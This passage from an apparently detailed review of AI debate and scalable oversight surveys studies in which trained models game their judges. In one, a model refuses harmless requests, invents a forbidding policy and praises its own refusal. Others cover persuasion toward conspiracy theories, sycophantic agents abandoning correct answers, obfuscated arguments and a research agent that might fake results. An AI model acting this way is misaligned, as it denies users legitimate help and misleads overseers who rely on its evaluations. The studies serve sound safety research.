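Against judges that scored immediately, the models soon earned close to the maximum reward, while the scores the large model gave them fell. Bigger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this but did not prevent it. Against the reasoning judges, the large model's scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rapidly, so the training looked successful by the scores alone.

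Liu and colleagues read about 100 responses from the best-scoring model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, invented a policy that forbade them, and added a favorable assessment of its own refusal. The large model scoring these responses kept rating them highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

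The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the creative writing part, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two models that Liu and colleagues trained scored much lower there, so the exploit may depend on which model learns it.

A judge's performance on ordinary responses poorly predicted how it would hold up in training. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses without reasoning first reached 87.8 for agreement with the large model, where 100 is perfect, and a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Yet training against the 14-billion-parameter judge produced responses that the large model rated poorly, while training against the reasoning judge produced responses that misled the large model into giving high ratings. Better reasoning seems to have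 blocked the easy exploits but left one that also worked on stronger judges.

Liu and colleagues did not include a critic, which could easily have pointed out that the request was harmless and the policy invented. It isn't clear that this would have helped, because a judge that ignores a warning in its own instructions might also ignore the same warning from a critic.

### Why a judge accepts answers it could have refuted

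In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used grade-school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, solved each problem several times and judged its own solutions without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO on pairs of solutions to train the model to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, but copies of the model do not argue against each other. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring an answer format that left little room for reasoning.

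After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou explains the gap with a simple formula. If a is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

acceptance rate = a × t + (1 − a) × f

In one of the three runs, a was about 0.20, t about 0.97 and f about 0.91 after training, which gives an acceptance rate of 0.92. Since neither t nor f can exceed 1, the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a. That limit is 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy after training was less than 9 points. The danger of overrating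 a model is therefore greatest on problems that are hard for it, where developers also most need help with supervision.

The judge solved 93% of these problems when working alone, so its mistakes were not due to a lack of ability. But when Zhou showed it the trained model's wrong answers and told it to recompute each one and reject any it was unsure about, it still accepted 71.9% of them. That rate fell to 1.2% after a single change, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's.

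Zhou attributes this to anchoring, in which seeing an answer pulls the judge's own reasoning toward it. A judge that solved the problem independently and accepted only matching answers would accept a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake. It would therefore accept wrong answers no more often than its own error rate, about 7% here. The actual rate was ten times as high, so the judge's calculation depended on the answer it was checking.

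Adding other judges helped much less. Judge models from Meta and Google, which had not been used in training, also accepted wrong answers more often after the model was trained. A panel of three judges that required a unanimous vote still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

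Two of Zhou's checks limit these findings. When Zhou trained Google's Gemma 3, the judge's approval rose in only three of five runs. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. Training this short had little chance of making the model more correct under any reward, so the flat accuracy under the judge-approval reward is weaker evidence against that reward than it seems. The rise in wrong answers the judge accepted is stronger evidence, because it did not occur when the reward was correctness.

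Making the judge answer first works best when the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test, judges picked their favorite from 16 programs for each task. With an eight-billion-parameter judge, the share of picks it approved exceeded the share that worked by 38 percentage points, and answering first cut this gap to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, answering first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points. The remedy is therefore weakest on the problems debate is meant for, which the judge cannot solve.

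Zhou notes that the evidence concerns a single model facing a judge, as in consultancy or the single-player baseline in Google DeepMind's debate experiments, and that debate is a separate case. A critic might stop the judge from anchoring on the first answer by giving a reason to doubt it, but the judge might also anchor on the critique, even if it is false.

### Competition without rebuttal

Debate adds to this kind of training a rival for the judge's approval and a chance for each side to answer the other. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) added a rival but no chance to reply. Its models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people, who each chose between two messages about the same subject. The model then trained on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version,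 it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

After the second kind of training, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. Real people agreed in the one case El and Zou checked, preferring the trained model's sales pitch 520 times out of 925. The messages also became less honest by most measures, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description did not mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. GPT-4o looked for such problems in all the messages:

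| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation about news | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The exception was the figure for Llama's news posts, which became both more popular and more accurate. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and some may be side effects of training rather than something the audience rewarded. After the simpler kind of training, Qwen misrepresented products 57% more often than before, but it won almost exactly half of its comparisons.

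Liu and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment with competition but no rebuttal. The judge compared responses to the same request in pairs, and each response's reward was the fraction of its comparisons it won. The model again learned to manipulate the judge, this time by making the user's request appear to include extra demands that its response met. It scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, close to the scores of OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model.

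Competition alone is not enough to keep a model honest. It seemed to help in Arnesen and colleagues' one-round debates, but those debaters defended incompatible answers and a program checked their quotations. In El and Zou's experiment, both messages promoted the same thing, so neither side had a reason to reveal an unfavorable fact, and the audience had no product description or news article to check the messages against. A rival probably helps only if it gains from exposing the truth and the judge can recognize it. Neither experiment included a version in which the models could reply to each other, so we can't tell from them how much rebuttal adds.

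### When the judges are people

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested persuasion on people, whose own knowledge and suspicion of machines might make them harder to mislead than model judges. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory with each participant, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In a check of the theories discussed in the first three of the four studies, about 91% were false.

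| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

Arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive on average, but it more often changed people's beliefs by a very large amount. With the first model, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The table omits GPT-5.2 because it mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, which lowered belief by 14 points.

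Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its arguments against them about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the conspiracy theory. When it did argue for one, it kept 64% of its usual effect, mostly by choosing true facts that supported a false conclusion, as debaters can in Kovařík and Carey's game with the switches. An instruction to be accurate may also lose its effect under training that rewards persuasion, as seems to have happened with El and Zou's models.

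Costello and colleagues came closest to testing rebuttal when they corrected what the first model had told participants. After it had argued for a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation refuted its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging for debate, but correction was easier here because nobody defended the theory and participants knew which side to trust. A judge in a debate has to work out which side to trust while both are still arguing.

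People do not necessarily learn from experience whom to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, which judges in debate training normally lack, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

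*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 points more than even elite competitive debaters did. After the debaters had received further coaching, the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, and its advantage over them disappeared. This suggests that the advantage came mainly from the volume of information the AI provided. Length limits in a debate would at least stop one side from winning that way. But each listener heard only one side, and the issues had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether an opponent would have helped listeners reach the truth.

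In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments for human judges, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the 9-point difference between the groups' final accuracies is a safer estimate of the benefit than the 16-point rise.

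Model judges gained less reliably in Carro and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Results were more favorable in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where model judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% after debates, about 8 points more than the people themselves. Neither study trained its debaters against their judges, so the debaters had no chance to learn which false arguments work.

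## Debaters that give in to each other (2025–2026)

Debate can also fail when the debaters stop disagreeing. If one has the right answer but drops it when another objects, no debater is left to expose the error. Most of the evidence on this comes from group debate, in which several models, usually called agents, discuss a question and then vote, with no judge or winner.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three agents over two rounds of discussion. In each round, they showed each agent the other two responses and prompted it to use them as advice in updating its own. The natural comparison is a vote on the same agents' first answers, before any discussion.

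The ten groups combined GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B in different proportions. On common-sense questions, discussion lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of seven groups on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and of four on grade-school mathematics. Many of these drops are within the margin of error, but some are large, even in groups with mostly stronger models. For example, a group of two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 82.6% to 75.8% on the mathematics problems.

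Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent shared its answer. That looks like social pressure, although switching can be sensible in that position, because an agent is probably wrong when two equally able peers agree on a different answer. Switching is a mistake when the peers are less reliable, and the prompt contained no information about which peers those were.

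Wynn and colleagues tried to stop the harmful switches with an idea from political science, where survey respondents give less partisan answers to factual questions if they are paid for correct ones. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximize the total. Right-to-wrong switches did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. However, the payoff was only described in the prompt and was not used to update the models' weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a real training reward.

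### Measuring sycophancy between agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in these systems as agreeing too readily with another agent, putting harmony ahead of the agent's own job. A debater is supposed to keep an accurate answer when others disagree, but a sycophantic one gives it up to match a wrong answer. A sycophantic judge repeats whichever answer sounds polished or confident instead of assessing the answers independently.

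They measure this in three ways. The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one is right. It is the share of these questions on which the agents do not all end up agreeing on the right answer or, if there is a judge, the share on which the judge picks a wrong one. The negative agreement rate is how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement. For the sycophancy score, GPT-5 mini reads the exchange and rates from 0 to 100 how much an agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself.

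The first measure, the collapse rate, is the share of debates starting with one agent right and another wrong that don't end with both right. It therefore includes debates that end in disagreement, even if one agent stood by the right answer throughout. When two copies of Qwen3-32B discussed common-sense questions, the rate was 81.7% without a judge and 41.3% with one, partly because a judge always ends the disagreement. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 83.6% without a judge to 86.7% with one. One copy working alone scored 85.5%.

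Across the common-sense experiments, debaters' sycophancy scores correlated at 0.902 with how often they abandoned correct answers, and judges' scores correlated at 0.639 with their collapse rates. The debaters' correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so the debaters' two measures partly count the same switches.

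A better test is to change how agreeable the agents are. Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that disagrees readily to a "peacemaker" that values harmony over accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers generally did worst, and the best pairs often combined a peacemaker with a troublemaker. The differences were modest. Two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the common-sense questions. This range covers 45 combinations, so some of the best one's lead is probably luck.

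The judge's character made little difference, probably because an agreeable judge still has to reject someone when the debaters disagree, and a prompt to favor harmony gives it no reason to prefer either side. The same judge could still be too easily persuaded in consultancy, where it hears only one side.

### Conformity and other causes

An agent may change its answer after a discussion because it read its peers' responses or because it reconsidered the problem on its own. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects in *The Cost of Consensus*. Each team consisted of ten copies of a model with seven or eight billion parameters, which answered, revised twice and then voted. In group debate, each agent saw the other nine responses. In self-correction, it received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw peers' reasoning about unrelated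 problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding relevant information.

| Test and model | One model, one attempt | Group debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Hard arithmetic, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Hard arithmetic, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard academic questions, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
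| Hard academic questions, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard academic questions, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Self-correction did better than group debate in every row and used less than half as many tokens, though group debate often looks impressive when compared with a single attempt. Group debate was significantly worse than the better of the two controls in four of the six rows.

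Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the failures of debate to three causes. In conformity, agents adopt the most common answer. In contextual fragility, the extra text leads an agent to abandon a correct answer, regardless of what the majority thinks. In consensus collapse, at least one agent still has the correct answer, but it loses the vote.

Their more convincing evidence of conformity comes from Llama's results on arithmetic. After group debate, 67.6% of its agents gave the same answer, compared with 46.5% after self-correction, yet the team was no more accurate. Their most striking figure is that Qwen agents gave the previous round's majority answer 85.5% of the time on the academic questions. This is less convincing because it includes agents that already held that answer, and an average of 87.2% of each team agreed before anyone had seen a peer's response.

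Ministral's collapse on arithmetic, the worst result in the table, has a different cause. Its agents abandoned correct answers 70% of the time, but they agreed with each other less after debate than after self-correction. The team was right after self-correction but wrong after group debate in 100 cases. In 56 of these, most agents had started with the correct answer, so following that initial majority would have kept the team right.

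The evidence for consensus collapse is also ambiguous. On the academic questions, at least one Llama agent had the right answer 69.3% of the time after group debate, but the team was right only 45.0% of the time, a gap of 24.3 points. The gap was larger, at 41.7 points, after self-correction, where agents had no peers to give in to. With ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often pick the right answer by chance.

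### Rewarding agreement

None of these experiments trained the agents to debate, but Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) did in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, using agreement as the training signal. In their method, developed at Meta, three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The majority's final answer then takes the place of ground truth. In one version, a new response earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. In another, DPO trains the model to prefer the majority's responses to the minority's.

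With DPO, an eight-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 22.9% to 46.0% when it answered alone, and from 32.8% to 59.7% when three copies discussed and voted. In the version with rewards of 1 and 0, groups trained on the majority's answers scored 44.8% on these problems, while groups trained on ground truth scored 48.6%. On grade-school problems, the groups trained on the majority's answers scored slightly higher, at 84.2% to 83.2%.

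Some of the improvement came from models learning to give an answer within the 256-token response limit. Before training, they often ran out of room. An untrained two-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions with five options, where guessing would have scored about 20%. Samanta and colleagues report that the gains persisted when they tested the models without the limit, so learning to answer within it does not explain all of the improvement.

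A consensus reward can teach correct answers because a majority is often more reliable than its members. If five agents each answer two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so most of the labels are wrong. The method is therefore least trustworthy on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

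One of the discussions that Samanta and colleagues print shows how this happens. A car has used 4 gallons of gas to travel 100 miles, and the question is how far it can go on a full tank of 12 gallons. The answer is 300 miles, but two agents said 48 and outvoted the third, which was right. Suppose that there are five agents instead and three of them share the error. The table gives each response a reward of 1 or 0 and subtracts the group's average to get its advantage:

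| Answer | Agents | Consensus reward | Advantage | Ground-truth reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 miles (wrong) | 3 | 1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 300 miles (correct) | 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | +0.6 |

The consensus reward makes the reasoning that led to 48 more probable and the correct reasoning less probable. Next time, four agents may give the wrong answer, and the one that disagrees will then have an advantage of −0.8. With DPO, the three wrong responses and two correct ones form six pairs, and the model learns to prefer the wrong response in each. Using the ground truth instead of the consensus would reverse all of these signals.

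When the prompt includes the other agents' responses, a model can also earn a consensus reward by copying the majority answer without checking whether it is right. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify existing biases. Among groups of the small Qwen model, unanimous answers to grade-school problems rose from 13.4% to 43.4%. Either better mathematics or more copying could have produced this increase. Accuracy rose too, so at least some of the new agreement was on correct answers.

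### Rewarding correct answers after a disagreement

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning keeps the discussion but rewards correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, University of Maryland, 2026) starts with ordinary RLVR, in which the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and earns +1 for each correct final answer and −1 for each wrong one. The method then puts two of the eight into a new prompt, presenting one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The model must find where they conflict, criticize the errors, and either defend its answer or switch. It writes several replies, which are scored in the same way, and training uses both the original solutions and the replies.

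Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the two solutions. One picks them at random, and the other picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. In the gas tank example, the second rule would pair 48 with 300. The reward depends on the final answer, so a reply that ends with 300 gets +1 whether the model held firm or changed its mind, and a reply that ends with 48 gets −1 even if it agrees with most of the group.

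They compared the result with the same RLVR training without the extra prompts. Five copies of each trained model answered problems from four mathematics benchmarks, discussed them for one round and voted. The table shows average accuracy when training paired the two most common answers:

| Model | Ordinary RLVR, before → after discussion | Self-Debate RL, before → after discussion |
|---|---|---|
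| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Discussion barely helped models with ordinary training, but it helped all three models that had practiced on disagreements. The practice also improved their answers before any discussion. More computation does not seem to explain the gain, because the middle model, trained for 125 steps, reached 55.8% after discussion, compared with 52.9% for 200 steps of ordinary training.

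For that model, Liu and colleagues also counted how often individual agents changed their answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, switches from wrong to right rose with training from 5.3% to 9.4%, and switches from right to wrong fell from 3.3% to 2.2%. Telling agents about a payoff had failed to produce this improvement. On the easiest benchmark, however, discussion still lowered the group's accuracy from 87.0% to 85.9%, possibly because wrong solutions were longer than correct ones and took up more of the prompt.

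Further rounds usually helped at first and then hurt. Liu and colleagues explain this with a model of how an agent's probability p of answering correctly changes. Hearing what equally reliable peers think leaves p unchanged on average, so any expected improvement has to come from the agent's own critique of their reasoning:

expected new p = p + δ / (S + C)

Here δ is how much the critique favors the correct answer beyond what the agent already believed, S is the weight of its existing beliefs, and C is the weight that each round adds. As S grows, the same quality of critique changes p less. Meanwhile, the agents read the same material and become more alike, which makes their vote less informative. If ρ is the correlation between their answers, N agents are worth only this many independent ones:

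effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7. A group can therefore look increasingly certain while its vote becomes less useful.

Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning needs known answers during training, so it cannot by itself supervise a model on questions that nobody can check. It also has no judge or contest, and a reply's persuasiveness does not affect its reward. Its results show that models can learn to use disagreement well when the reward depends on correctness, but not that they would learn this from a judge's verdicts.

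### Does training cause the convergence?

Studies so far show that prompted models give in to each other, but not that debate training causes this. Wynn and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Bertalanič and Fortuna all kept their models' weights fixed. They suspect that earlier training on human approval made the models agreeable, which is plausible, but none of them compared models with and without that training.

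Rewarding consensus is the most likely way to produce sycophantic convergence, but in Samanta and colleagues' main experiments it made models more accurate on average. In one comparison, however, they rewarded agreement with a vote on the agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, and the accuracy of two Llama models on grade-school problems fell by 22.3 and 13.5 points. A consensus reward can therefore do harm, but sycophancy between agents did not cause this drop, because no agent had seen another's answer. A direct test for sycophancy would compare how often agents switch from right to wrong answers before and after consensus training, as Liu and colleagues did for training on ground truth.

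### Why opposed rewards create a different problem

Zero-sum debate does not reward agreement itself. For example, a judge might accept the proposer's correct answer with probability 0.9 if the critic concedes and 0.7 if the critic raises a false objection. The critic's reward is one minus that probability, so it gets 0.1 for conceding and 0.3 for objecting. Under a consensus reward, it would get the full point for agreeing with the proposer. An initially agreeable model will concede in some of its early zero-sum debates, but those concessions score below its average, so training makes them rarer.

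By the same arithmetic, the critic has an incentive not to concede when the proposer is right. Objecting raises the critic's expected reward whenever it makes the judge even slightly less likely to accept the answer, and some critics trained in 2026 did learn to object to correct answers. Conceding a correct answer would be better for the critic only if a false objection made the judge more likely to accept the answer, or if the rules penalized false objections directly.

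## Hard-to-check arguments and the attempt to train prover–estimator debate (2020–2026)

A critic can also lose when its objection is right. It may detect that an answer is wrong but be unable to locate the mistake, and a judge who isn't shown the mistake has little reason to accept the objection. The 2018 theory avoided this problem only by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power.

A proposer might defend the false claim that 8,051 is prime. Computers can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding what divides it, so both debaters can know the claim is false. The claim would be true if no number from 2 to 89 divided 8,051, so the proposer says that none from 2 to 45 does and none from 46 to 89 does. The critic picks a half to challenge, the proposer splits that half, and so on until the judge checks a single number. Since 8,051 is 83 × 97, the critic needs to steer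 the judge to 83. A critic that can't work this out has to guess, and it lands on 83 about once in 88 debates. Otherwise, the judge checks a number that doesn't divide 8,051, and the proposer wins.

The number 8,053 is prime, so an honest proposer who made the same argument about it would win all 88. With numbers this small, the judge could tell the two proposers apart by trying every divisor. The numbers used in cryptography have hundreds of digits, so nobody could check more than a tiny part of the range, and the two arguments would look the same.

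### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can locate the flaw. The problem came up when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions. They had found remedies for several other tricks, but not for this one. For example, some debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater (a teammate, when the debaters were people) who had not seen how the debate continued and so could not adjust the meaning to fit.

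They used factoring only as an illustration, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They were worried about a more general recipe that seemed to work for almost any false claim F. The proposer picks a related statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false: the second if A is true, or the first if A is false. Nobody can tell which one it is without working out whether A is true.

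The proposer can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four steps, one of them false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 steps, still with only one false. A judge who checked 100 of them at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding the false one.

Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano drew up two for their physics questions, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step. An expert may also know an answer from long experience and have no short argument for it that a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues similarly that an AI model's own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write out.

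Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted with arguments small enough to be searched for flaws, and with arguments robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They thought that many important decisions depend on arguments of neither kind.

### Making the proposer find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the splitting but changes who has to find an error. The proposer, now called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. An estimator replaces the critic, and gives the probability that each subclaim is true rather than attacking any of them. The prover then picks the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for the judge to decide.

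At each level, the prover also bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0). On average, the bet pays:

reward = rᵏ × bet × (new probability − old probability)

The old probability is the one the estimator gave the claim before the prover split it. The new probability is the one implied by the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims. Here k is the number of levels left and r is a fraction, so more reward is at stake as the debate gets closer to the judge. In the last round, the judge's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the new probability. The prover also gets an initial reward of rᵈ⁺¹ times the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer, where d is the number of times the prover splits the claim. The estimator's total reward is the negative of the prover's.

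Suppose that the claim is that most of three studies found a drug effective, and all three did. There is one split, into a subclaim about each study, and r is 2/3. The prover answers truthfully. The estimator can be honest, or it can give the claim only a 10% chance and then choose how to estimate the studies:

| Estimator's play | Opening payment | Consistency bet | Judge's check | Prover's total |
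|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10% for the claim, then 100% for each study | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10% for the claim, then 40% for each study | 0.04 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

If the estimator lies about the claim and then tells the truth about the studies, its estimates contradict each other and the prover wins the bet. If it still lies about the claim but keeps its estimates consistent, its estimates for the studies must be far off, and the prover wins when the judge checks one of the studies. The estimator therefore loses least by being honest. A prover that gave the wrong answer to an honest estimator would get nothing.

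Suppose the prover defends a false claim with four steps, one of them false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can assign a probability of 0 to the whole claim and 75% to each step, which is consistent if exactly one step is false. The prover has to find an error in these figures. If it picks a step and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, which averages to zero. The estimator only has to know how likely a flaw is, whereas the critic in the older game lost if it could not find the flaw.

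### Which arguments the proof covers

The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest argument, so the protocol needs a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about its subclaims have a limited effect on its conclusion. Whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong:

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The three studies have ρ = 1.5. Two of them must be wrong to overturn the majority, and if each is wrong 10% of the time, that happens at most 15% of the time. If 60 of 90 studies support a conclusion that needs a majority, ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 do, ρ is 50, because reversing any one of the 50 would remove the majority. An argument that needs all q of its steps to be true, such as a mathematical proof, has ρ = q. The protocol sets r = 1/ρ, so the developer has to choose in advance how fragile an argument to allow.

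An honest argument might have 1,000 steps, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator could give the claim a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 99.9%. The honest prover then gains 0.001 when the judge checks a step. A dishonest prover whose argument has one false step among 1,000 also gains 0.001 in 999 out of 1,000 debates, and loses 0.999 in the other. Telling the two provers apart would take thousands of debates, which is the problem Barnes and Christiano described.

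For stable arguments, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful, provided that it can answer every subclaim in its argument correctly. It also proves that for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of its answers that are correct. This second guarantee does not require stability, so a prover cannot escape the limit by obfuscating with an unstable argument. Together, the guarantees mean that a prover facing the best possible replies gets the highest reward by answering nearly all questions correctly. However, the protocol may reject a true answer if the argument for it is unstable.

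The June 2025 version contained an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. A July 2026 revision, with three additional authors, corrected it. The first version also proposed building stable arguments by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* stresses that the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent. If three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent and 10% of the time when their errors come from the same faulty data. The revised definition of stability requires the bound to hold however the errors are related.

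The second guarantee is of limited practical use for training. The proof shows that a good estimator exists and needn't be vastly larger than the prover, but it constructs that estimator with a procedure that needs the true answer to every subclaim. Developers can't run this procedure, so they would have to find a good estimator through training. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim in a split, which multiplies to 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee also requires the estimator to have roughly the same knowledge as the prover. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary of the work, Irving wrote that the guarantee would not hold if the prover were a much stronger model.

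Barnes praised the mathematics in the same discussion but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. She said that the protocol did not solve her original examples and that it ruled out arguments in which errors accumulate from step to step. She hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that most of what models know might have a compact and stable argument, but nobody has measured either.

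*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) replaces the estimates with a simpler game for the same class of arguments. The proposer lists its subclaims and marks each as true or false. The critic can either win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim to pursue. For example, the proposer might claim that 60 of 90 papers support a conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at most 45 do, so at least 15 of the 60 are misreported. A critic that picks one of the 60 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a false one. With five levels of splitting, it reaches a false step that the judge can recognize in about one in 1,000 debates. This is a weak signal, but checking every branch would take almost six billion steps.

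The same paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only for verdicts on individual questions. Within that model, the 2020 conclusion about long, fragile arguments was therefore right. Other information may still help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where arguments are most fragile, and debate only the rest.

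### What training would have to deliver

Even a perfect protocol is useful only if training reaches the strategies the theory describes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The paper calls the agent honest if its answers are correct, so its argument concerns the proposer's accuracy, not whether debaters argue fairly.

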